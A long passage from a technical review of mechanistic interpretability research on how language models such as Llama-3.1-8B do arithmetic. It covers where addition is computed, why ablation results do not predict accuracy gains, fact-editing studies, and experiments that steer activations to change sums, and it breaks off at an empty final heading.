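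The adder's position may also be partly explained by sharing, since an adder used for several kinds of question has to come after the last input to arrive in any of them. In calendar questions, the starting day seems to arrive only in the attention part of layer 18, so that layer's MLP is the first that can add in all of these tasks. Word problems and code also need more early preparation than bare sums, yet Naganna and colleagues could read the answers to all three at the same layer. The model may therefore compute plain sums a layer or two later than necessary because it uses an adder positioned for harder questions. Alternatively, the starting day could arrive late because the adder happens to be in layer 18.

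Tasks could share an adder equally well if it were spread over layers 16 to 20. A single-layer adder also has a drawback, because the model can use it only once per forward pass at each position. The second step of 2 + 3 × 3 would need other arithmetic neurons in a later layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues found that intermediate results depend on attention in widely separated layers, especially 5, 11 and 19.

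### How a few neurons can take over

Small networks sometimes end up relying on very few neurons, even when many more are available. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied this in a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Its input was 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of three of them. The network had to learn which three from 1,000 examples. It soon got all of these right, while its accuracy on new examples stayed at chance. Much later, that accuracy jumped to 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

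The researchers then removed the neurons with the smallest input weights until the network's predictions changed. After the jump, six or eight neurons were enough to reproduce all the predictions in each of five runs, far fewer than before it. The weights of these neurons grew rapidly just before the jump, while those of the others shrank. Merrill and colleagues attribute the sparsity to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, which continues to shrink unneeded weights after the network has learned its examples. Four neurons are enough for this task, but none of the five runs ended with that few.

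Weight decay could have a similar effect in Llama. If we ignore the curve in SiLU, a gated neuron's output is proportional to the product of the sizes of its three weight vectors. Suppose two identical neurons share a job that one neuron could do. Each must supply half the output, so its weights need to be (½)^(1/3) ≈ 0.794 times as large as the single neuron's. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, the cost of the pair relative to the single neuron is

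2 × 0.794² ≈ 1.26

So splitting the job raises the penalty by 26%, which favours a few strong neurons. But the penalty is the same whether those neurons are in layer 17 or layer 18, so it might explain why 28 neurons do so much of the addition, but not why they would all be in one layer. The experiments by Merrill and colleagues can't explain this either, because their network had only one hidden layer.

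Llama's critical layers seem to be in place by the end of pretraining, since Nepal and colleagues found the same ones in the base model and in versions with further training. They compared only finished models, so their results don't show when layer 18 became critical, or whether another training run would have made layer 17 critical instead.

### The same number codes in different models

Different models also learn to represent numbers in similar ways, apparently because they learn from similar text. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (*Convergent Evolution*, 2026) examined the embeddings, or starting vectors, of the numbers 0 to 999. In every language model they tested, these vectors had strong patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10. Older word vectors had the same patterns, and so did even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more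 often.

Number vectors can have a periodic pattern that a model can't easily use. To test for this, the researchers trained linear probes to read each number's remainder after division by 10, and scored them from 0% for guessing to 100% for perfect accuracy. The probes scored 85% on a transformer with 300 million parameters. On an LSTM, an older kind of network, they did no better than chance, even though its periodic pattern was stronger. The transformer's score fell to 29% when the researchers replaced the numbers in each training text with those from another text, and to 45% when they allowed only one number in each training sequence. The model evidently learns to encode the remainder partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby.

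A model with a usable code already has something like the circles that an MLP needs for addition, which may help explain why a short sum takes so few steps. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on sums with six and nine digits, the one with the usable code learned markedly faster than one that had seen only randomised numbers. But they studied embeddings, not the layers that do the addition. GPT-J also has such circles but spreads its addition over several layers, so the code doesn't determine where the addition happens.

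The usable code developed gradually during training on text, without the sudden jump seen in the parity network. The neurons that add might have developed differently.

Fu and colleagues also trained models from scratch only on sums. With numbers of up to nine digits, which span several tokens, the models learned the same code with both optimizers tested. These models had to add each group of three digits modulo 1,000, which favours periods that divide 1,000. With sums up to 999, where every number is a single token, the codes varied with the optimizer and the random seed. With one optimizer, the model learned to solve new sums under one seed but never did under the other. "6+8=" is one of these single-token sums, so Llama probably wouldn't have learned its circles from such sums alone. The result also suggests that chance can matter a great deal when a task allows several solutions, and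 it may similarly affect which layer handles addition.

### Pressures to spread the work

A model can also improve an answer a little at a time. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) argues that most layers do similar work and that the part of the prediction error caused by limited depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the layers would halve it. If addition worked this way, many MLPs would each improve the answer slightly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, the source of the "bag of heuristics" theory, describes something like this in Llama-3-8B, where middle and late MLPs together raise the score of the correct answer. But sums make up very little of the text that models learn from, so most layers could be similar on average even if one of them specialises in addition.

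The training objective depends only on the model's predictions, so it doesn't favor any of these arrangements. The training procedure can still affect which layers do the computation. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) compares ordinary models with ones that gain layers during training. The grown models do more new computation in their later layers, and their middle layers form blocks in which each layer has a repeating role. So which layer does addition may depend partly on details of training unrelated to arithmetic.

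Problems with several dependent steps should need more layers, because each step can start only when the previous one has finished. The evidence is mixed. Csordás and colleagues found that Llama doesn't use deeper layers for harder problems in the MATH dataset, or for questions that require more steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports similar results for tasks ranging from everyday scenes to competition mathematics. But when a model can write out its working, a harder problem may take more passes without making any single pass harder. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) avoids this problem by using questions about chains of family relationships with one-token answers. As the chains got longer, the models used more layers to combine information from different tokens. This task is closer to a bare sum.

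### Long sums and multiplication

Adding larger numbers can take several dependent steps. Llama reads 347600 + 231400 in groups of three digits and generates the answer, 579000, from the left. The first groups add up to 578, but 600 + 400 carries a 1, so the model must compute the carry before it can generate "579". A mechanism that adds 6 and 8 in one layer may not be enough for this.

Multiplication is harder still. Number the digits of two factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. The digit cₖ of the product is then

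sₖ = sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

cₖ = last digit of (sₖ + carry from the previous column)

For 8331 × 5015, the fourth digit from the right comes from 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 = 48, plus a carry of 1. The total is 49, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 4. The carry of 1 depends on the columns to the right.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers, writing the product from right to left without intermediate steps. A two-layer model got less than 1% of the products right, although about 81% of its digits were correct. It learned the outer digits but never the middle ones, which depend on the most products of digit pairs. A 12-layer model did no better.

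The same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy when the researchers first trained it with written steps and then gradually removed them. First-layer attention picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at various tokens. The second layer retrieves the products it needs for each digit of the answer. The computation is therefore spread over both layers and many token positions. In another experiment, the researchers skipped the written steps and trained attention heads in the second layer to predict each column's running total (49 in the example), which raised accuracy to 99%.

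So two layers were enough for the calculation, and ten more didn't help the model learn it. This suggests that ordinary training may easily produce mechanisms with one or two steps but often fail to produce longer ones. Researchers usually study prompts that the model answers correctly, as Feucht and colleagues did when they searched for the subspaces in Llama. Part of the apparent concentration may therefore also come from which calculations models can do in one pass. Larger models are less limited, though, and Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%.

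*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that the difficulty of multiplication comes largely from writing the digits in a row. If the digit products are arranged in a grid, each update needs only nearby cells, and a model with 321 parameters can multiply. The grid removes the long distances, but the model still needs several steps because it has to repeat its updates.

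### Experiments that could decide between the reasons

The proposed reasons predict different results if researchers train comparable models and find the adding neurons in each one:

| Experiment | Result that would help decide |
|---|---|
| Remove the finished model's adding neurons at earlier checkpoints | A sudden rise in their importance would favour competition between subnetworks, and a slow rise would favour gradual refinement |
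| Repeat training with other random seeds | The same layer each time would point to order, data or design, and different layers would point to chance |
| Train the same design with more layers | One layer at the same relative depth would suggest that addition is a single step, and a wider band would suggest refinement |
| Train with and without gated MLPs | A wider band without gating would support the argument that one gated MLP is enough |
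| Leave out calendar questions and word problems | Earlier addition would suggest that sharing sets the position |

No published study seems to have done any of these for an arithmetic layer. The closest example is about copying labels from examples in the prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tracks this ability across saved training checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. In the smaller model, copying a repeated label already depends on a particular set of 16 attention heads at the first checkpoint tested, after about 0.5% of the training text the study covers. A harder skill, choosing a label by its category, appears much later in the larger model and never in the smaller one. The same checkpoints could show when addition settles into a layer, but researchers would first have to find the neurons that do addition in a fully trained OLMo-2 model.

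## The argument from a located circuit to a predicted gain

Zeroing 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B lowers its accuracy on plain sums by about 70 percentage points. The intact model already gets 94.6% of the sums right, so perfect addition would raise its accuracy on the same test by only about 5 points. An ablation measures how many right answers depend on a component, but a gain can come only from problems the model gets wrong, where there are no right answers to lose.

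To predict a gain from the location of a circuit, we need five premises:

1. The model does the arithmetic at a known place.
2. The model's errors arise at that place.
3. The intervention makes that place compute better, not merely more strongly.
4. Later layers can use the improved result.
5. The intervention damages nothing else that the task needs.

Ablation supports only the first of these. If any of the others fails, the gain may be zero or negative, even if researchers have located the circuit precisely.

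### Where the errors start

A model can get a month question wrong even when its adder works. When Feucht and colleagues patched from wrongly answered month questions, the correct sum still appeared 63% of the time, so in those cases the error came after the addition.

The other 37% may not be addition errors either. Patches from month questions in general produce the expected sum only a little over 60% of the time, so many of these failures may come from the patching itself. Llama also gets about 95% of plain sums right with numbers up to 100, and the sums behind the month questions never exceed 36. A perfect adder would therefore probably correct few of the month errors. The layers that convert the sum to a month look like a better target.

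For plain sums, the evidence is less clear. Sun and colleagues found traces of the correct digit inside the model when its answer was wrong, but the adder may have produced a weak result, or later layers may have lost a good one. GPT-J's errors are more likely to come from the addition itself, since its wrong sums are usually off by exactly 10, as expected from its circular number code.

Models can fail at longer sums in other ways. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) assumes, and checks, that a model usually adds each pair of digits correctly. It attributes wrong digits to carries. A digit that is one too low means the model dropped a carry, and one that is one too high means it added a carry that wasn't there. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested leading 2025 models on increasingly long sums. Failed carries and misaligned digits together explained 87.9% of the errors in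 Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% in GPT-5 and 92.4% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Misalignment was often related to how the model splits numbers into tokens, and adding digits more accurately won't help a model that pairs the wrong ones.

### Better, not just stronger

Suppose the adder contributes a to the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival, and the rest of the network contributes b. The model answers correctly when a + b is above zero. An intervention that multiplies the adder's output by k changes the lead to

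ka + b

if the rest of the network doesn't react. With invented numbers, take a = 2 and b = −3. The adder is right but the rest of the network outvotes it, and doubling its output raises the lead from −1 to 1, which corrects the answer. Now take a = −2 and b = 3. The adder is wrong, but the rest of the network makes up for it, and doubling the adder's output turns a right answer into a wrong one. If both are negative, doubling only makes the model more confident in its mistake. Strengthening the adder therefore helps only if it is right and outvoted more often than it is wrong and corrected.

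Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to transfer an arithmetic improvement from one version of a model to another. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with rewards for correct maths answers, then used a sparse autoencoder to compare its activations before and after training. This network approximates each activation vector as a sum of 32 directions, called features, chosen from 12,288. The researchers picked out a small set of features that seemed to be used for arithmetic. Among other things, these features were strongly active in the original model's rare correct solutions and became stronger during training.

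Removing the set from the trained model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% and its MATH-500 accuracy from 20.8% to 11.7%. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point, and removing the arithmetic set had almost no effect on a test of general knowledge. In one example, the damaged model still laid out its reasoning but got the numbers wrong. (The paper also reports GSM8K losses of 30 to 37 points from removing the set in other tests, and doesn't explain the difference.)

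When Du and colleagues added the same directions to the original model, its accuracy didn't rise to match the trained model's. Holding the features at a chosen level worked better, but recovered only about 6 of the roughly 34 points that training had gained. The trained model keeps these features active throughout a solution, whereas in the original model they fade. Du and colleagues conclude that the features belong to a computation the model has to sustain, which a fixed intervention can't replace. A fixed level also can't represent a result that differs from one problem to the next.

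Another possible reason the experiment failed is that the features are at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, so at most one layer was left to use whatever the researchers injected. An improvement made earlier in the network might have had more effect. The removal results were also clear for this small model but inconclusive for the versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

A different injection in the same study worked much better. Training had also strengthened features for formatting, such as step breaks and answer markers. Adding these directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required wrapper from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of wrapper rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%, which is within the margin of error. The model could already write the wrapper, and the injection made it do so more often.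 A maths score can therefore rise a good deal with little change in the arithmetic. Doubling the strength of the injection reduced accuracy to almost zero.

### A ceiling on the gain

Even without knowing how an intervention works, we can put an upper limit on what it can achieve:

gain ≤ (error rate × share of errors that are arithmetic × fraction repaired) − new errors

Suppose hypothetically that a model fails 20% of problems, 30% of those failures are arithmetic, and the intervention fixes half of the arithmetic failures. The gain is at most 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. If the intervention also makes 2% of the previously correct answers wrong, it loses 1.6 points, which reduces the maximum gain to 1.4 points. If it makes 3.75% of them wrong, there is no net gain.

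This is a ceiling because a solution with a wrong sum may contain other mistakes too. The fraction repaired also can't exceed the share of arithmetic errors that start where the researcher intervenes, unless the intervention can compensate for errors made elsewhere.

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, classified by hand 583 wrong solutions by Llama-3.3-70B to problems from the 5,000-problem MATH test set. Mistakes in arithmetic, algebra or counting accounted for 23.2% of these, but only 61 solutions contained a plain numerical error. Correcting all 61 would raise accuracy on the full test set by at most 1.2 percentage points.

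Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, came close to measuring the ceiling directly. They replaced the numbers in 100 GSM8K questions with others of various sizes. Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o rewrote its solution as a program that followed the same reasoning but left the calculations to the computer. If the program gave the right answer, the model's only error was in calculation or, occasionally, in copying a number from the question. In a hand check of 200 responses, this method classified 197 correctly.

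| Model | Size of the numbers | Wrong because of reasoning | Wrong only because of calculation or copying | Second group's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | As many digits as the original | 5.0% | 0.4% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 to 1,000 | 7.8% | 3.8% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 to 10 million | 9.9% | 16.4% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | As many digits as the original | 14.5% | 1.9% | 12% |
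| Llama-3.2-3B | 100 to 1,000 | 17.0% | 25.1% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 to 10 million | 19.4% | 68.8% | 78% |

The column for calculation and copying gives the maximum gain from better calculation. Flawless calculation would gain Qwen 0.4 points on problems with ordinary numbers and 16.4 points when the numbers run into the millions. The model and the reasoning required are the same in both cases, so we can't predict from the circuit's location which gain to expect. A better single-layer adder may also fall short of 16.4 points, because problems with large numbers involve carries and long multiplications.

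The researchers also took calculations that models had got wrong within a solution and posed them separately, and the models got some of them right. Retesting only failures will usually produce some improvement, but the result suggests that some of the errors come from the surrounding text rather than an inability to do the calculation.

The share of errors that come from arithmetic also depends on the kind of problem. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) examined models' attempted proofs for the USA Math Olympiad and found that flawed logic was the most common error, while most models handled the calculations well. For engineering problems, Gull, Safder and colleagues report in *EngTrace* (2025) that experts traced most wrong answers to calculation slips. But Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.7% on these problems, so perfect arithmetic could add at most 1.3 points. An automatic check also flagged a wrong or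 wrongly rounded calculation in 14.3% of that model's correct answers. Experts reviewed 189 such flags across the models tested and confirmed 171. Fixing these slips would improve the working but not the score.

Even when we know how often each kind of error occurs, we don't know how many an intervention will fix. Yoshida and colleagues wrote a prompt that told models to check for the logic and reading mistakes that Llama-3.3-70B made most often. Compared with the standard prompt, it reduced the share of wrong answers by 0.8 percentage points in Llama and by 5.8 in Qwen3-32B, although it was based only on Llama's errors.

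New errors can also cancel the benefit. Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025), in *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, trained GPT-2 and FlanT5 models on about 1.3 million calculations before training them on GSM8K solutions. The models' accuracy on the calculations inside those solutions improved by 11.7% on average, but the change in their GSM8K scores ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 5.3. The losses were in two GPT-2 models that had only about 7,000 solutions to train on. The researchers think the extra arithmetic training made these models harder to adapt to word problems. In another experiment, adding the calculations to a general training mixture raised GPT-2 Large's GSM8K score by 1.3 points but lowered its average on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 19.0% to 18.0%. These are small, old models, and the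 training changed all of their weights, so the results don't test whether location matters, but they do show that training can improve a model's arithmetic while making it worse at something else.

### The same argument about facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already tested a similar argument on factual knowledge. If a model stores "Paris is in France" in a particular layer, the argument goes, that layer should be the best place to change the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and located each with causal tracing, a form of denoising patching. It adds noise to the subject's tokens, restores the MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

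They then edited the weights of one MLP at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer. For each edit they calculated

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. With the editing method ROME, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the method's usual target, edits were even slightly less successful on facts that tracing had located there more strongly.

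The ROME result is less striking than it looks, because the method's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one can override what the model retrieves in another.

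Their experiments don't cover arithmetic, and they warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. The goals also differ. Editing a fact means making the model produce one answer the researcher already knows, which almost any layer may be able to do. Improving addition means getting new sums right, which requires the two numbers being added and a working calculation. Fewer layers may be suitable for that, so location could matter more for arithmetic than for facts. Addition could also be harder to improve in any layer.

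Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the reverse inference, that a successful edit at a located component confirms the location. They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model as the likely location of truthfulness. A simple steering method made the model more truthful when they applied it to these heads, but did little at random ones. When they instead optimized the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen one. They also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, and for five of them the edit worked as well as fine-tuning across the whole model. The chosen heads had stood out under the simple method partly because it used the same activation statistics to choose the heads and to steer them.

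*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues, in reply to Hase and colleagues, that some ways of locating knowledge are better than others. It identifies the components where a model looks up a fact and fine-tunes only those. The resulting edits held up better when the researchers changed the format of the question or answer, or tried to retrain the model on the old fact. This is encouraging for layer 18, where the evidence also concerns a mechanism and not just the presence of information. But the method made edits more robust, which doesn't imply that it can make a model better at a calculation.

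Later work on editing still finds that position matters. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) argues that which part of a model is trained affects how well the model learns a change, applies it to reworded prompts and avoids applying it where it doesn't belong. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports that fine-tuning at well-chosen positions outperforms earlier editing methods, even with 100,000 edits and in models with up to 72 billion parameters. It selects those positions by comparing the results of tuning at different places, without first locating each fact.

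### How location can still help

The best reason to use a circuit's location is that it narrows the search. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and its 32 layers form 528 blocks of one or more consecutive layers. Testing an intervention on every neuron and block would take a lot of compute. The layer 18 study reduces the first candidates to 28 neurons and a few neighbouring layers, which is useful even if nobody can predict whether the gain will be zero or five points.

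Fact editing gives this some support. ROME's usual target, layer 6, was chosen from tracing results averaged over many facts, and edits there reached an average score of 99%. Tracing also highlighted the last token of the subject, and edits there worked better than edits at other tokens. Tracing failed to predict the best layer for a particular fact, but on average it identified places where edits worked.

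Knowing the mechanism also lets researchers make predictions that an experiment can refute. If an intervention improves the adder in layer 18, it should help with hours and weekdays as well as plain sums, provided the errors start there, and have little effect on pronouns. The same intervention at the last token in layer 10 should do little for plain sums, because the numbers haven't reached that token yet. If the mechanism works correctly on problems that the model gets wrong, as is often the case with problems about months, researchers know to look for the error in later layers.

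Steering, selective training and looping can all test such predictions. Each needs a comparison with the same intervention at other layers, given the same amount of tuning, because a gain from intervening at layer 18 wouldn't by itself show that the location was responsible.

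## Changing activations where the sum is represented

If layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B (counting from 0) holds a sum as a set of angles, a researcher should be able to change those angles to the ones for another number and get that number as the answer. Changing activations during a run to produce a chosen output is called steering.

### Turning the circles to a new number

Feucht and colleagues steered Llama with the probes that read a sum's sine and cosine for each period. They had trained these probes only on plain sums, but also used them on questions about months, weekdays and hours. For each period T, the method first reads the current position on the circle from the vector h at the last token:

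s = w_sin·h + b_sin

c = w_cos·h + b_cos

r = √(s² + c²)

Here w and b are the probes' weights and r is the radius. The method then takes the angle of the target number n′, which is θ = 360° × n′/T, and moves the vector to that angle at α times the original radius:

h′ = h + (αr sin θ − s) w_sin/‖w_sin‖² + (αr cos θ − c) w_cos/‖w_cos‖²

After doing this for each period, the researchers let the later layers run as usual.

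Take "What month is four months after March?" The sum is 7, so the answer is July. To make Llama answer June, we set the sum to 6:

| Period | Angle of 7 | Angle of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 72° |
| 10 | 252° | 216° |
| 20 | 126° | 108° |
| 50 | 50.4° | 43.2° |

Suppose the radius for period 10 is 1. With α = 1, the point moves a distance of 0.62 around the circle. With α = 10, it moves 9.2, about 15 times as far, and ends up well outside the circle.

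The researchers changed these five periods for months and hours, all six for plain sums, and only 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays. They steered every question towards every month, day or hour, and small plain sums towards each total from 0 to 23. On average, probability moved to the intended answer in all four tasks. The researchers show this in heat maps and give no success rates. Results varied more for individual questions, with steering working for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January".

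All the main results used α = 10. Feucht and colleagues take the need for such a high value as a sign that these features alone may not fully override later computation. But when they copied whole result subspaces between prompts without enlarging anything, the answer usually changed as predicted, so later layers can respond to a sum of normal size. The probes' directions probably cover only part of what later layers use. Steering would then leave the old sum elsewhere in the vector, and the new one would have to be large to outweigh it.

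Values of α may not be comparable between implementations. The formula above follows the paper's full algorithm, which divides by the squared length of each w. The version in the paper's main text divides by the length instead, so the same α changes the activations by a different amount unless every w has length 1.

### Stronger pushes and more layers

Yudin repeated the experiment with his own probes and counted a success when the target became the top answer. At layer 18 alone, he first got 60% on plain sums (chance is 4%), 55% on weekdays (chance is 14%) and 65% on months. The weekday figure covers only the 68 questions that Llama answers correctly without steering. He then varied the strength and the number of layers in separate experiments:

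| Experiment | Layers steered | α at each layer | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 18 | 5 | 65% | 79% |
| Strength | 18 | 10 | 45% | 66% |
| Number of layers | 18 | 10 | 44% | 60% |
| Number of layers | 18 to 22 | 10 | 6% | 0% |

Plain sums also did best at α = 5. Every task got worse above α = 10, and by α = 20 the weekday and month results were near chance. The size of the advantage at α = 5 is uncertain, because 5 was the best of several values tried and success at layer 18 varied between experiments even at what seems to be the same strength.

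Yudin expected steering at five layers to improve control because he believes each of them holds its own copy of the sum. Instead, Llama stopped naming days or months at all. It seems more likely that these layers pass along a single sum. A change at layer 18 would then already reach the others through the residual stream, and steering them too would push the same sum again.

He attributes the collapse to later layers receiving activations about ten times larger than any in training. Size can't be the full explanation, because steering layer 18 alone also enlarges the circles tenfold, and it still worked on most month questions. The enlargement would compound if he measured each radius after the previous push, but he doesn't say whether he did.

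In another test, he divided a fixed total strength of 10 among several layers. Plain sums improved, while weekdays and months got worse. This suggests that steering the later layers interferes with turning a number into a day or month, a step that plain sums don't need. Plain sums also declined only mildly when he steered all five layers at full strength. But the weekday and month results had already collapsed when he steered layers 18 to 20, before the circles of days and months become reliably readable. For this explanation to hold, the conversion would have to start earlier than those circles suggest.

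Yudin had also steered a two-layer network he trained to divide modulo 97. Several methods worked at least 95% of the time on that network, so its results did not predict well how Llama would respond.

### Staying close to activations the model produces

Yudin had better results with a method from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. He averaged the layer 18 vectors from questions that Llama correctly answers with "Monday", did the same for the other days, and fitted a curve through the seven averages. He then replaced the vector at the last token with points along this curve. Between Monday and Friday, a straight path and a curved path are

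straight: h′ = (1 − t) × Monday average + t × Friday average

curved: h′ = S((1 − t) × u₁ + t × u₂)

where t runs from 0 to 1, u₁ and u₂ are the two days' positions along the curve, and S turns a position into an activation vector. On the curved path, Llama's answer moved from Monday to Friday through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. On the straight path, the answer at the midpoint was Sunday.

Sunday is less strange than it looks, because Friday is four days after Monday but only three days before the next Monday. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of a straight line between Monday and Friday would lie on the weekend side, between Saturday and Sunday. It would also be only 22% of the radius from the centre, where little distinguishes one day from another.

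Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast for weekdays, months, letters and ages, mostly using layer 28. Near the middle of some straight paths, the total probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single day, month, letter or age. Points on the curve lie close to vectors the model produces in normal runs, so later layers can process them as usual. Fourier steering at α = 10 creates vectors the model probably never produces.

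This method gives smoother control but less information about the adder. It replaces everything at the last token, so it doesn't test whether the circles alone determine the answer. Yudin also doesn't report a success rate for it to compare with the 79% for months. Building the curve requires averages labelled by answer and a known order for them. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes that requirement and reliably produces the target answer on four arithmetic tasks, though the researcher still has to choose the target.

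### Changing one digit of an answer

Baeumel and colleagues changed one digit of an answer at a time. They ran Llama-3-8B on a base problem such as 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of one digit's neurons with those from another problem, such as 261 + 512 = 773. Replacing the activations for the units digit should give 573, with the first two digits of 578 and the last digit of 773.

They tested 200 pairs of problems without carries. For the hundreds group, the probability of the expected hybrid rose from 0.23% to 45.79%. The table gives changes in percentage points. Its last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is the total probability of outputs other than the eight possible combinations of the two answers' digits.

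| Digit group replaced | Gain for the expected hybrid | Loss for the original answer | Went to other outputs | Hybrid became the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 30.9 | 78.9 | 29.8 | 51% of pairs |
| Tens | 22.8 | 57.3 | 26.1 | 33% |
| Hundreds | 45.6 | 77.0 | 24.8 | 68.5% |

The neurons clearly influence their own digit more than the others. But about a quarter to a third of the probability in each test went to unrelated outputs, so the intervention also disrupted the model. These figures may also somewhat overstate how well the intervention works, since the researchers report the best cutoff for each group. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the hybrid became the top answer for only 15% to 33.5% of pairs.

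The method also breaks the rules of addition when a carry is involved. If the new units come from 7 + 5, the last digit should become 2 and the tens digit should increase by 1. Starting from 578, the model should therefore write 582, but intervening on the units neurons mostly favoured 572, which has the new units digit without the carry.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to change the carry while Olmo-3-7B-Instruct worked through sums in writing. Dalton could read the carries from the activations with probes, but steering along the probes' directions failed. Dalton then used DAS, the method that learns which part of a vector to swap, on 64 new pairs of problems. The swap should have changed only one digit. It produced the full predicted answer in 12.5% of pairs in the final model and 1.6% at an earlier training stage.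 Patching activations at layer 27 never worked, and the interventions may have been in the wrong place.

### Correcting answers instead of redirecting them

In all these experiments, the researcher supplies the new answer, either as a target or through another problem. To improve accuracy on new sums, an intervention has to work without being given the answer.

A researcher could use the steering formula to increase each circle's radius while keeping its current angle, which would strengthen whatever sum the model has computed. This might not help with month questions, even though Llama often gets the sum right and then names the wrong month. When Feucht and colleagues copied sums from plain addition into month questions, large sums led to much the same wrong months as in normal runs, so the step of converting the sum to a month seems to fail on large sums. Neither they nor Yudin reports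 testing the effect of increasing only the radius.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, improved accuracy without supplying answers by changing the embeddings, or starting vectors, of a few numbers. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a probe based on sine and cosine waves read every number from 0 to 999 correctly except 0, 4, 977 and 999. The researchers kept the probe fixed and adjusted those four embeddings until it read them correctly. On additions involving these numbers, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications it fell from 8.5% to 7.7%.

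The researchers didn't use any sums to adjust the embeddings, so this is an improvement on new problems. It also fits the argument for a targeted gain unusually well, because they identified a likely source of errors, repaired it, and put the numbers into a form that the rest of the model already uses. But they made the repair at the input and didn't need to know where the model adds.

The overall benefit is also tiny. In a broader test, the model got 2.58% of additions wrong, and 4.61% of those errors involved a badly encoded operand. Eliminating every error of that kind would raise accuracy by about 0.12 percentage points. The researchers call the scale of the experiment anecdotal.

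*The Shape of Addition* tests steering closer to the output. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the correct digit from the last layer's vector, then pushed the vector in the direction of the predicted digit. They chose the strength of the push on one set of problems and tested it on another. Each problem added three ten-digit numbers, or three twelve-digit numbers for Qwen3-8B. For comparison, they also replaced the model's digit with a small neural network's prediction.

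| Model | Correct digits, before and after steering | Correct whole answers, before and after steering | Correct whole answers with replaced digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3% → 88.3% | 28.1% → 28.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.9% → 82.1% | 31.7% → 30.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.3% → 94.7% | 56.3% → 57.7% | 64.4% |

In Gemma, steering raised digit accuracy by 9 points but slightly reduced the number of fully correct answers. Steering also makes some correct digits wrong, and one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. In Qwen3-4B, it corrected 31% of the wrong digits and made 3% of the right ones wrong. Because right digits were much more common, it corrected roughly 4.2 digits in every 100 and made 2.6 wrong. If these new errors were spread evenly, more than a quarter of the previously correct answers would contain at least one.

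The best method for Qwen3-4B got 32.4% of whole answers right by overriding a digit only when separate readings of the column total and the carry ruled it out. Overriding digits improves accuracy more than steering does here, but it leaves the model's own calculation unchanged. Steering can't improve the addition either, because no layers remain after it. It only helps the model output a digit that the probe has already recovered.

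### How much the researchers could predict

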